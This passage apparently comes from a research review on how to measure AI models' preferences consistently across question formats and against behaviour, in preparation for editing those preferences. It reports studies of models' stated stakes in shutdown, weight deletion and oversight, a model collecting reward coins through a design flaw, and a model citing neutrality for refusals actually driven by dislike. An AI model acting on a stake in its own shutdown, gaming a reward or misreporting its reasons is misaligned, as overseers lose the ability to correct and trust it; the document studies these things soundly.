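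The typical error is to overlook the penalty. A model that always picks 3 may be indifferent to the penalty or may not have noticed it, and a model that picks 1 has probably misunderstood, because 2 earns more and is just as safe. Keeling and colleagues checked that all nine models picked 3 every time when there was no penalty. Mikaelson and colleagues added rank 0, where the prompt mentions the penalty but sets it to nothing. GPT-4o's fitted curve for shutdown implies that the model picked 3 only about 10% of the time at rank 0, so it was responding largely to the mention of shutdown rather than its severity.

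Nobody in these studies imposed the pain or the shutdown. In the running example, the researcher could enforce the penalty by making the model sort r words whenever it picks 3. A second version would make it write r metaphors instead. If the model prefers creative work, it should switch away from 3 at a higher r for metaphors than for sorting, provided the two tasks take a similar amount of text.

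### Costly choice: paying a price

Willingness to pay is the price increase that exactly cancels the appeal of a feature. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, inferred it from 240 choices between two hotel rooms. The rooms differed in price and six other attributes, including the view, the floor and access to a club. The prompt makes the model an assistant that must decide for a user by answering A or B. A logit model, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with utility built up from attributes, estimates a coefficient β for each attribute. After standardising the attributes, Reusens and colleagues calculate, ignoring the sign of the price coefficient,

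willingness to pay = (β_feature × σ_price) / (β_price × σ_feature)

where σ is the standard deviation of the attribute. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the harbour view has a coefficient of 3.09 and price one of 13.25. The standard deviations are about HK$566 for price and 0.5 for the view, which gives HK$264 a night. The figure was HK$511 for Llama 3.3 70B and HK$771 for guests in an earlier study of people.

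Here too, the model may not treat the cost as a cost. Several smaller models had positive price coefficients, as if they preferred to pay more, and Reusens and colleagues excluded them. Willingness to pay also depends on how a feature is described. When the researchers removed a clause about breakfast and cocktails from the description of the club, Llama's willingness to pay for access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Because the user pays the bill, these figures reflect how a model spends someone else's money. For the running example, the prompt could offer three points for metaphors or five for sorting, and vary the points. Willingness to pay would be the number of points the model gives up to do the creative task.

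Asking a model directly for a price or exchange rate is simpler but riskier. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked models for the rate at which they would trade one outcome for another and got usable answers only 71.9% of the time. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) recommends checking a model's dollar valuations against its choices at varied prices before relying on them.

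### A common scale

These scores come in different units. Hung standardised utilities, switch points and the logarithms of exchange rates separately for each combination of model and instrument, subtracting the average across items from each score and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a model rates the creative tasks 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0 and the repetitive ones 3.8, 3.7 and 3.6. The gap between the two averages is only 0.4 points, but it is 1.85 standard deviations. Standardising corrects for ratings that are close together, but it magnifies random error by the same factor.

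Standardising also removes any change that affects every item equally. A researcher can keep such a change visible by standardising the scores from before and after an edit with the pre-edit mean and standard deviation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* instead rescales the amounts in each instrument for economic choices to common tokens, keeps relative prices intact and fits one utility function to all the answers.

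The table gives the score to standardise for each task, with higher values always meaning that the model favours the task more.

| Method | Model's response | Score for each task before standardising |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | One letter | Bradley-Terry utility, with the effect of option order removed |
| Numeric rating | One number | Average or expected rating |
| Ranking | An ordered list | Plackett-Luce utility, or average rank with the sign reversed |
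| Free text | Prose | Average label from the judges, or utility fitted to their comparisons |
| Doing the chosen task | One letter, then the work | Bradley-Terry utility, or the average probability of choosing the longer list |
| Giving up points | A digit from 1 to 3 | Switch point when the task is the penalty |
| Paying a price | One letter for each priced pair | Points given up to do the task instead of a fixed reference task |

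## Do different question formats agree before any edit is made?

Once each method gives every task a score, a researcher can check how well the methods agree on the unedited model. Suppose an edit later raises the scores of creative tasks in pairwise choice but not in rankings. If the two methods correlated at .8 before the edit, the unchanged rankings are evidence against a general change in preference. If they did not correlate at all, the rankings may never have measured this preference, and there is no reason to expect them to show the edit's effect.

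Three studies from the second half of 2026 gave unedited models the same items in different formats. Their results suggest quite different levels of baseline agreement between formats.

### Fifteen outcomes through five instruments

Earlier studies of model preferences reached conflicting conclusions, but they differed in models, outcomes and instruments all at once. Hung therefore kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the instrument. The 15 outcomes all concern the model itself, including shutdown, deletion of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), human oversight, criticism, memory across conversations, and engaging or repetitive work.

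Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed each of five instruments five times. One was the forced choice used by Mazeika and colleagues. Another was self-prediction, in which the model predicts a choice it is about to make. Two were versions of the points game called ramps, one with stakes graded in numbers and the other in words. The last asked directly for an exchange rate between outcomes.

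Averaged over the models, forced choice and self-prediction put the outcomes in nearly the same order (r = .99), and the numeric and verbal ramps also agreed closely (.86). There was no sign of agreement between the two pairs. Forced choice correlated at .01 with the numeric ramp and at −.29 with the verbal one. The .99 belongs near the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum, because the model is answering almost the same question twice. A study that used only forced choice and self-prediction could therefore have reported nearly perfect but largely uninformative convergence between two methods.

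Hung then standardised the scores and divided their variance among its sources.

| Source of differences between scores | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some outcomes score higher with every model and instrument | 17.9% |
| An instrument favours certain outcomes, whichever model answers | 29.7% |
| A model favours certain outcomes, whichever instrument is used | 2.7% |
| A model favours certain outcomes on one instrument only | 18.6% |
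| The same question gets different answers on repetition | 31.1% |

Differences between models' rankings are either the same on all instruments (2.7%) or specific to one of them (18.6%). The instrument-specific part is 87.6% of the two combined, calculated before rounding. So if a study using one instrument finds that GPT ranks an outcome higher than Gemini does, a different instrument will probably not reproduce the difference.

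Part of that figure is measurement error. To find out how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model's answers all came from a single set of utilities. The instrument-specific share averaged 27.8% in the simulations, stayed below 36.5% in 95% of them, and never exceeded 44.2%. In the real data, the share stayed between 78% and 93% when any single instrument or model was left out.

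The simulations' benchmark of 36.5% may be too low, though. The five models in the main analysis have similar rankings when averaged over instruments, with correlations between .62 and .95. If the simulated models differed more than that, they had more model-specific preference to detect. Correcting for this could shrink the gap, but it would not explain why the instrument-specific part is seven times the size of the stable part.

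### What the 87.6% means for a single model

The 87.6% figure covers only differences between models, which can be unstable across question formats even when each model's own ranking is stable. It does not mean that 87.6% of a model's preferences come from the question format. Suppose pairwise choice gives model A scores of 1.2 for metaphors, 0.2 for crossword clues and −1.4 for sorting, and gives model B 1.0, 0.4 and −1.4. Ratings give the same numbers with the two models swapped. Within each model, the two methods correlate at .99. But the differences between the models on metaphors and crossword clues reverse when the method changes, so the instrument-specific share is 100%.

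For a single model, the comparison also includes the first two rows of the table. Variation common to all five instruments, whether or not other models share it, makes up 20.6% of the variance (17.9 + 2.7), while variation that depends on the instrument makes up 48.3% (29.7 + 18.6). About 30% of the repeatable variation in one model's scores is therefore common to all five instruments. Even with random error removed, two of these instruments would correlate at about .30 on average over one model's outcomes. That average includes two pairs of near-duplicate instruments, so pairs from different families correlate less.

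Agreement also varies widely between outcomes. For each outcome, Hung measured how well the instruments agree on which models favour it more. Agreement was highest for human oversight, where the average of all five instruments had a reliability of .89, above the usual standard of .80 for decisions about an individual case. Criticism reached .77, engaging work .62 and repetitive work .46, while weight deletion, memory across conversations and two others scored zero. The .89 means that the instruments agree on how the models differ about oversight, not that the models like being overseen. It is also probably partly luck, because it is the highest of 15 estimates, each based on five models.

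### How far to trust the result

The study is a one-author preprint from a research sprint (a short organised event), and parts of the plan were never carried out. The most serious omission is a behavioural instrument, which would have measured choices made during a task. All five instruments record a model's answers about what it would choose or accept.

The main analysis excludes three of the eight models because of missing answers. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions, and every scorable exchange rate it gave was exactly zero, so its exchange rates cannot be ranked. Gemini stayed in the analysis although 96% of its exchange rates were zero, so its standardised profile on that instrument depends entirely on the few that were not. However, the exchange rate cannot explain the main result, because the instrument-specific share is at least 81% whichever instrument is left out.

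Both negative correlations in the study involve the verbal ramp, which may contain a mistake. Hung had to write its wording for favourable outcomes because the original game by Keeling and colleagues had only an unfavourable version. If some of the scores are reversed, the correlation of −.29 is an artefact. It is unlikely that all of them are, because correcting them would change the correlation between the two ramps from .86 to −.86. An error could still affect only the favourable outcomes. Neither error would change the correlation of .01 between forced choice and the numeric ramp.

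With 15 outcomes, the usual 95% interval around that .01 runs from about −.5 to .5. Hung concludes that the families produce unrelated orderings, but the correlations alone can't rule out a moderate relationship.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, is more encouraging about some formats. It tested 35 versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 5,144 situations. These came from four collections and ranged from everyday dilemmas to conflicts over AI policy. For ratings, the model was shown one ready-made response at a time and picked one of six phrases, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". For choices, it was shown two responses, in both orders, and picked the one closer to what it would do or endorse. For free answers, it wrote what should be done and why, without being shown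 any responses.

The simplest test is whether a model chooses the response it had rated higher. Ten models passed every check that Chetvergov and colleagues had set in advance. For the median model, the higher-rated response won about 73% of the time, and the best model, Qwen3.6 27B, reached 86%. Chance is 50%, and tied ratings counted as half a win. Another seven models favored the higher-rated response in all four collections but failed at least one check, often because too few of their answers were usable. The remaining 18 could not be tested. Most were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions and seldom kept to the answer format.

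To bring in the free answers, Chetvergov and colleagues used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes security, benevolence and power. A language model trained to recognise these values scored how far each text supported or opposed them. Every model thus received one profile of ten values per format. Over the 17 models with complete data, the median rank correlations were:

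| Formats compared | Median correlation between profiles |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | .73 |
| Choices and free answers | .50 |
| Ratings and free answers | .43 |

The rating and choice profiles, which agree at .73, are both built from the same ready-made responses and value scores. Each free answer is a new text, so the two lower figures may partly reflect the change of material as well as the change of format.

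A stricter comparison measures how much more similar the value profiles from two formats are when they come from the same situation than when they come from two situations paired at random. Similarity is measured by cosine, which is 1 for profiles that point the same way. For ratings and choices, using the same situation raised similarity by .44 to .87, depending on the model. For ratings and free answers, the median increase was only .07. A model's ratings and free answers can therefore show broadly similar priorities overall but have little in common on a given dilemma.

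The scoring of free answers is too incomplete to show whether the formats really disagree. The scorer found a value in only 53% of the answers, and none of the 35 models met the study's rule of at least 80% coverage in every collection. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore treat the claim that a model has one value profile across formats as unmeasured, and do not count the low figures as evidence against it. When people annotated 200 free answers, three times each, they agreed only moderately on which values were present (Fleiss' κ = .415, where 1 is perfect agreement). Scoring errors may make .43 and .50 underestimates.

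Different formats can produce different answers that don't contradict each other. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to advice about personal growth and building a support network. In the pairwise comparisons, it preferred a different response, whichever order the options appeared in. When it answered in its own words, it recommended seeing a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources. All of this could be sensible advice for the same person, but a score based on ten values would still register a shift from one value to another.

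Free-text and multiple-choice answers agree much better when the model's own free-text answer is one of the options. Chetvergov and colleagues paired each free-text answer with the ready-made responses and asked the same model to choose, showing each pair in both orders. On a scale from −1 (always the ready-made response) to 1 (always its own), the median was .79, and all 17 models with enough usable data favoured their own answers. This could be because the free-text answer expresses what the model prefers, because the model favours its own style, or because an answer written for the question is better than a ready-made one.

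Another comparison of ratings with pairwise choices falls between these results. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews experiments by Ren and colleagues in which models read transcripts of conversations presented as their own. The models rated how happy each conversation had made them, from 1 to 7, and separately picked which of two had made them happier. Across 42 models the two measures correlated at .47 on average, and they agreed better in larger models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* also reports this trend. Williams doubts that either measure captures anything like pleasure, since a model might be judging how good a conversation was or playing a role. That is less of a problem for measuring a preference in the sense used here. But both questions use the word "happy", so some of the correlation may come from how the model understands that word.

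### Votes and maximum amounts

The most striking disagreement between formats comes from a survey about water quality. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models the text of a published survey of American households, with each model acting as adviser to a family of four. In the referendum format, the model votes Yes or No on a policy that would improve water quality in return for an annual tax for five years. There were nine policies and ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000, with ten votes on each combination. In the open-ended format, the model names the maximum acceptable tax.

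Claude Haiku 4.5 voted Yes in all of its first 600 votes for a household earning $75,000, including those on policies costing $3,000 a year. But when open-ended questions asked it to name a maximum, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, depending on the policy. GPT-4o mini voted Yes 87% of the time at $3,000 but named maximums between $400 and $1,200. The open-ended questions described a household earning $100,000, which should have raised the maximums, so the difference in income makes the contradiction worse.

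A habit of answering Yes would explain the votes. Alexander and Kling always listed No before Yes, so they can't tell a bias towards Yes from a bias towards the second option. In either case, Haiku's votes contain almost no information about the value of clean water, and an edit that changed that value might not change the votes. The open-ended answers have a problem too, because the amounts rose by a factor of 2.8 for Haiku and 2.3 for GPT-4o when the models could reason before giving a figure.

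Alexander and Kling asked the open-ended question only of the four older models, so their results don't show whether the formats agree in newer ones. The newer models may do better. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted Yes and GPT-5.6 Terra did so only 8% of the time, and both voted Yes less often as the price rose, as economic theory predicts. Alexander and Kling also calculated willingness to pay from the votes in two ways and found no serious conflict. This is a weak test, as they acknowledge, because both calculations use the same votes.

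### Why the three studies give different impressions

No model appears in more than one of these studies, and the preferences have little in common either. The statistics differ just as much.

| Study | Preferences | Models compared | What has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hung | Outcomes for the model itself | Five in the main analysis, all recent | How models differ from one another |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Values in human and AI dilemmas | 17 open-weight models | The order of ten values within each model |
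| Alexander and Kling | The worth of cleaner water | Four older models | Amounts in dollars |

The choice of statistic matters most. A correlation within one model counts any ranking that the formats share, including one that nearly all models share. In the *STONIC* study, power comes last on average in both choices and free answers. Models that all put power last will show some agreement between formats even if none of their distinctive preferences carry over from one format to the other. Hung's 87.6% excludes the common ranking.

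Both kinds of agreement matter for a preference edit. Before the edit, the editor wants to know whether two methods' rankings of tasks correlate within this model. The edit then tries to move the model away from that ranking, perhaps to a preference that few other models have. Natural differences between models are the closest existing example of such departures, and in Hung's data, the differences found with one instrument mostly did not appear with another. A deliberate edit may be larger and more consistent than these differences, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

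Measurements can also rank models in the same order but give them different scores. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the cultural values of 20 models with choices between two options. The ranking was stable across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures, but the scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A shift like this would count as disagreement in Alexander and Kling's study, which compares dollar amounts, but would not affect the correlations in the other two studies.

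Agreement between formats also depends on the trait, even when the model and the statistic stay the same. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) scores each model relative to the average of 25. On responsiveness, Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and a panel of language models judging it placed it 2.5 above. On deference, it rated itself 1.4 above, but the panel placed it 1.8 below. The panel's scores are uncertain by more than one standard deviation, but the contrast fits the wide range between human oversight and weight deletion in Hung's results.

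Published figures therefore can't replace a baseline for the particular model and preference being edited. Before training, the editor should run the same tasks through every method at least twice to measure each method's reliability. The six tasks in the running example are too few for this. If two methods correlate at .50 over six tasks, the 95% interval runs from about −.52 to .93, which is too wide to show whether they agree. Over 60 tasks, it runs from .28 to .67. If a method gives consistent scores when repeated but doesn't correlate with the others over 60 tasks, it is probably measuring something else in this model. The editor should replace it before the edit, so that the edit's results can't influence that decision.

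## Do stated preferences agree with what models do?

The comparisons so far are between different kinds of question. A model that had only learned to describe itself differently could pass many of them, so a test must also compare the model's stated preferences with its behavior, again starting with the unedited model.

There are three possible explanations when a model's stated preference doesn't match its behaviour. The model may describe a preference it does not have. The behavioural task may measure something else, such as obedience to instructions. Or the model may have the preference, but too weakly to affect what it does in that task.

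### Letters in four rooms

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about. Asked which topic they would like most, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mainly named consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 named AI and creativity. The researchers then wrote 20 letters on each model's favourite topics and put them in one room of a simple virtual building. Three other rooms also held 20 letters each, with coding problems in one, repetitive tasks in another and criticism of the model in the third. After a tour of all four rooms, the model could move around, read and answer letters, or wait.

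Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, it explored freely. In the second, it had 200 coins and, after its fourth letter, had to pay 20 to enter the favourite room, 2 to enter the criticism room and 10 to enter either of the others. In the third, it started with no coins and earned 2 for entering the favourite room, 20 for the criticism room and 10 for either of the others. The table shows what percentage of the letters each model read were in the favourite room. A model that ignored the topics would read about 25% of its letters in that room.

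| Model | Free exploration | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read at least twice as many letters on the topics they had said they liked as on any other theme, but Sonnet 3.7 did not. Opus 4 may not have responded to the coins, since its drop from 42% to 33% has a standard error of about 7 points, calculated from the individual sessions. Sonnet 4 clearly did, reading an average of 4.6 letters of criticism and 2.5 on its favourite topics when entry earned coins.

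Tagliabue and Dung argue that a share of 25% still shows a strong preference when the favourite room costs ten times as much as the cheapest one, because a shopper would buy almost none at that price. This argument works only if the models cared about coins. If they didn't, 25% would indicate indifference. The models were not told what coins were for, and in all but two of the cost sessions with a recorded balance, they finished with more than half their coins unspent. One payment also bought access to all 20 letters in a room, although Sonnet 4 failed to understand this and sometimes paid again without reading anything.

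The rewards created a different problem because models earned them by entering a room, not by reading. Sonnet 3.7 went in and out of the criticism room and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. Tagliabue and Dung accept that this may be a design flaw, but reply that every model would have behaved the same way if the task had measured only coin-seeking. Opus 4 once refused to enter any more rooms because it considered its coin-collecting hypocritical. The refusal is some evidence that the task measured more than coin-seeking, but models could also differ simply in how hard they pursue a score.

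Sonnet 3.7's stated preference could still be accurate despite its 26% in free exploration. In four of the ten sessions it read exactly two letters in each room, and it usually stopped early, claiming to have answered everything. When the researchers told it how many of a room's 20 letters it had read, it finished the whole room before moving on. It seems to have treated the building as a job to complete, which would hide any preference among the topics.

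The models' self-reports were also unstable. In a second experiment, the models completed a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire with possible scores from 42 to 294. Asking Opus 4 to put its answer in a code block raised its average score from 178 to 204. Sonnet 3.7's average rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to rate an unrelated fictional conversation. Wellbeing is not a preference, but shifts this large from irrelevant changes to the prompt make any single self-report hard to trust.

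### What happens when a model may answer "Depends"

Tagliabue and Dung compared one favourite theme with three others. *Mind the Gap* compares stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in 24 models. The stated ranking comes from abstract questions about which of two values matters more. The revealed ranking comes from 3,000 dilemmas in which the model chooses between two actions that favour different values. The dilemmas are fictional, so the revealed ranking reflects choices about described situations, not things the model actually did.

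When the models had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. The researchers then let the models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlations rose markedly, from about .2 to about .7 for Llama-3.1-405B.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Each value is compared with 15 others. Suppose a model clearly prefers privacy in four of its comparisons, clearly prefers the other value in one, and has no real preference in the remaining ten. If neutral answers are left out, privacy wins 80% of the time. Creativity, with two clear wins and three clear losses, wins 40%. If the model has to choose every time, the ten comparisons without a real preference also count, and they outnumber the other five. If privacy happens to win three of its ten and creativity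 seven, privacy wins 47% overall and creativity 60%, so their order reverses.

When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Several gave neutral answers so often that too few clear choices remained to rank 16 values. The same models can therefore appear consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the researcher allows.

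These results suggest that many of the preferences are weak. When a model has a clear preference in the abstract, its choices in dilemmas tend to match, and the disagreement comes mostly from comparisons where it has little preference. More capable models also showed closer agreement between their abstract preferences and their choices in dilemmas when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (ρ = .58 across 16 models). But a model that answers "Depends" to a dilemma may have a strong preference that varies with the circumstances.

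Reminding models of their stated values didn't reliably make their choices match those values, so the mismatch probably isn't just a failure to bring the values to mind. The researchers put each model's own stated ranking into a system prompt and ran the dilemmas again. Choices matched the ranking modestly better in a few models, including Ministral-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but worse in many others, and consistently worse in the Claude models. The paper cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which system prompts improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. A list of 16 may be too long to apply, and a ranking doesn't specify how to weigh several lower-ranked values against one higher-ranked value. Since a system prompt is a preference edit, these results show that an edit can state the desired ranking explicitly and still not bring a model's choices closer to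 it.

### From advice to effort

A stronger test measures the preference in one conversation and looks for its consequences in another, without telling the model to act on it. Slama, Souly and colleagues did this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) with five leading models from two providers, which they do not name. They first had each model choose one entity from each of the 2,556 possible pairs of 72 potential donation recipients. Then they asked each model for advice on behalf of a user.

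The models' advice closely matched their stated preferences. Across entities, preference correlated at .94 to .98 with advice on which of two should get a donation, and at .80 to .91 with advice on how to divide $100,000. The advice came in separate queries, so the model could not have been copying an earlier answer. But the preference and donation questions were very similar, since the model had to pick one of the same two entities in both. The donation prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have invited the model to use its own preferences. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the correlations of .94 to .98 are therefore closer to reliability than to validity.

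Refusals are better evidence because the researchers did not ask the models about them. They repeated each donation question until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models needed more attempts for entities they liked less, with correlations of .57 to .83. The models' explanations did not reliably reveal this pattern. Model B cited neutrality in 87% to 94% of its refusals whether it liked the entities or not, although it refused more often when it disliked them.

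Preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. In one test, a model answered 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Accuracy rose with preference for the entity in two models (ρ = .55 and .64), showed no significant relation in two others, and tended to fall in the fifth. Even in the model with the .64 correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. With thousands of questions per entity, random error is so small that a tiny effect can produce a high correlation. Researchers therefore have to report the size of the effect separately, because a correlation measures how regularly behaviour follows a preference.

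Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks that required tools, such as web research and computer security challenges. They compared each model's five favourite entities with its five least favourite and found no significant difference. They warn that this part of the study could have missed a small effect.

The writing competitions in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* test effort more directly. Texts written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of comparisons. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, giving 28 combinations of model and task. For none of these combinations was the 95% interval for the win rate, corrected for making 28 comparisons, entirely above 50%. With a direct appeal for effort, 25 combinations met this criterion.

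The criterion is strict, since with at most 300 comparisons in each combination, a favoured outcome would have needed to win about 59% of them to pass. The pooled result is more informative because its interval of 48.7% to 53.6% makes an average advantage of more than about four points unlikely.

The researchers also tested several explanations for the null result. If the favoured outcomes were not attractive enough, the win rate should have risen with the gap in utility between the two outcomes, but it did not. The models could have written better, since texts written with the appeal for effort easily beat those written under the ordinary prompt. Texts for favoured outcomes did no better than the ordinary texts, winning 48.6% of comparisons. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference. The models did take some account of the competition's consequences, because texts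 written for harmful causes won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no cause. But the researchers had picked causes that training probably taught models to avoid, so this drop may reflect trained caution.

Slama and colleagues suggest two reasons why a consistent ranking might have so little effect on performance. Training for helpfulness may push a model to do good work whoever benefits, so that accuracy and writing quality mainly measure helpfulness. Or the rankings may be associations learned from text, which produce regular answers but don't motivate the model. We can't tell from the two studies which explanation is right, but they do show an editor that the quality of a model's work is a poor test of whether its preference has changed. A preference has more opportunity to affect which task a model chooses, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

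### Questionnaires and observers

Self-reports can also be compared with observers' ratings of behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* measures five traits by three methods, as in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The traits are habits of language models rather than preferences. Guardedness, for example, means caution and a readiness to refuse ambiguous requests. Each model answered 300 questionnaire items 30 times and replied to 20 ordinary user prompts five times each. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

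The correlations below compare the same trait across methods, so they correspond to the bold values in the earlier matrices.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
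| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The two sets of observers largely agree with each other, but the models' descriptions of themselves match neither. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average. Random error doesn't explain the mismatch. The questionnaire scores have reliabilities of at least .93 and the human ratings of guardedness have a reliability of .62, so correcting for unreliability only changes the guardedness correlation from −.14 to −.14 / √(.94 × .62) = −.18. Verbosity is the partial exception, with a correlation of .40, but with 25 models the interval includes zero. Models that called themselves verbose also did not write noticeably more words (r = .12).

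This is weaker evidence that the words are wrong than it appears, because two kinds of self-report in the questionnaire also disagreed with each other. The questionnaire included short scenarios in which the model chose one of four responses, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements about the same tendencies (r = −.07). The gap between words and conduct may therefore come as much from the change of format as from a real difference between the two. The correlations also concern differences between models, as Hung's did, so a single model's words could still predict its own choices among tasks.

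Self-reports of responsiveness agreed better with the model judges' ratings (.53) than with people's (.18), even though both had rated the same kind of replies. The difference is only just significant (p = .04), and the test was not corrected for the other traits. Controlling for length and formatting did not remove the agreement with the judges. Language models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant is like, which would affect both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. Anyone who uses a language model to score an edited model's free-text replies should therefore check some of the scores against human ratings.

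### One conversation or two

The questionnaire study measured general tendencies, which poorly predict specific acts in people too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) instead asked 11 models about the exact behaviour each task would test. For example, an item might ask whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. They measured risk-taking with the card game, sycophancy with a test of conformity to a group, honesty with a test of stated confidence, and implicit bias with a word-sorting test.

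The researchers varied the temperature, the random seed and the wording of the prompts to obtain about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour for each model and task. The correlations therefore show whether a model's self-reports and behaviour rise and fall together across these conditions. The questionnaire and the task shared one conversation in half of the design, while in the other half the task came in a new conversation without the questionnaire.

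| Task | Words and behaviour, same conversation | Words and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one setting and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within one conversation, the correlation averages .40 across the first three tasks, similar to the correlations between intentions and behaviour in people. The same models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire barely predicted their behaviour (.07 at best). So questions predict behaviour better when they closely match it. In the running example, asking whether a model wants to write metaphors or sort words should predict its choices better than asking whether it values creativity.

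Much of this agreement depended on the questionnaire being in the same conversation. For sycophancy, the agreement disappeared in separate conversations because the models' behaviour changed. As the last column of the table shows, their self-reports were fairly similar in both settings (.59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. In Qwen 235B, behaviour in the two settings correlated at −.96, so the conditions that made it most sycophantic after the questionnaire made it least sycophantic without it. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that answering questions about a policy acts as a weak instruction to follow it. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behaviour when the conversations were separate.

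Implicit bias is the odd case, because models gave more stereotyped answers under conditions where they stated a stronger intention to sort without bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this reversal, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. That explanation may not apply to models. The reversal also appeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, so it cannot come from the questionnaire influencing the task.

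The researchers also tried editing each model by prompt, giving it a persona, which is a short description of a character to play. This generally made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but it did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it. For honesty, the correlation in separate conversations fell from .53 to .38.

### Telling the three readings apart

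Suppose a model says it prefers creative work, but it picks a sorting task over a metaphor task when choosing metaphors loses it two points. An editor can first remove the penalty. If the model now picks metaphors, it probably has the preference but values it at less than two points. If it still picks sorting, the editor can try another behavioural task that uses a different kind of response and no points, such as letting the model choose what to do in an open session. If it chooses creative work there, that would suggest the first task measured something else, perhaps a liking for short answers. If it chooses sorting there too, its stated preference is probably wrong.

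The same reasoning suggests different explanations for the published gaps between what models say and what they do. If a gap exists because a preference is weak, it should shrink as the preference gets stronger, which is roughly what happened when *Mind the Gap* left out the neutral answers. Weakness is a less convincing explanation for the writing competitions, where a larger difference in utility brought no improvement. Either text quality doesn't reflect this kind of preference, or the ranking describes only how the model answers comparisons. Guardedness is the most likely case of a self-report using the wrong words for the behaviour, because human and model judges agree with each other about the behaviour but not with the self-report. But both groups rated replies to the same 20 prompts, and different behaviour might have matched the questionnaire better.

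Several interpretations can be true of the same model, but a behavioural measure whose results don't repeat can't support any of them. Behaviour in Kocielnik and colleagues' sycophancy task changed completely between conversations, so no set of self-reports could have predicted it. Before an edit, the editor should therefore repeat the behavioural tasks too, running each one in a fresh conversation that includes no questions about the preference.

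## Which methods share little with the training format?

Suppose an editor tries to make a model prefer creative tasks to repetitive ones by fine-tuning it on questions such as "Which would you prefer to do? Option A: write ten metaphors. Option B: sort ten words. Answer with only A or B." Testing the edit requires methods on which the model would not improve just by learning to answer such questions. Campbell and Fiske recommend methods for which the researcher has no prior reason to expect shared method variance. Where that is impossible, they advise varying the material, the situation, the role of the observers and the scoring.

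Their data on trainee psychologists suggest how much overlap between methods can increase agreement. Staff and teammates agreed closely about who was talkative (.82), but teammates and the trainees themselves agreed much less (.43). Staff and teammates both judged from the outside, and the staff could consult the teammates' ratings before giving their own. But the staff and teammate ratings were also each averaged over three judges, which made them more reliable than the self-ratings, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.

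### Seven features that methods can share

A method's *response form* is what the model must produce, such as a letter, a number or a paragraph. Methods can also share the kind of judgement (comparing options or assessing one alone), the items and wording, and the role given to the model (describing itself, advising a user or doing work). They can share the scorer, the type of conversation and the consequences of the answer as well.

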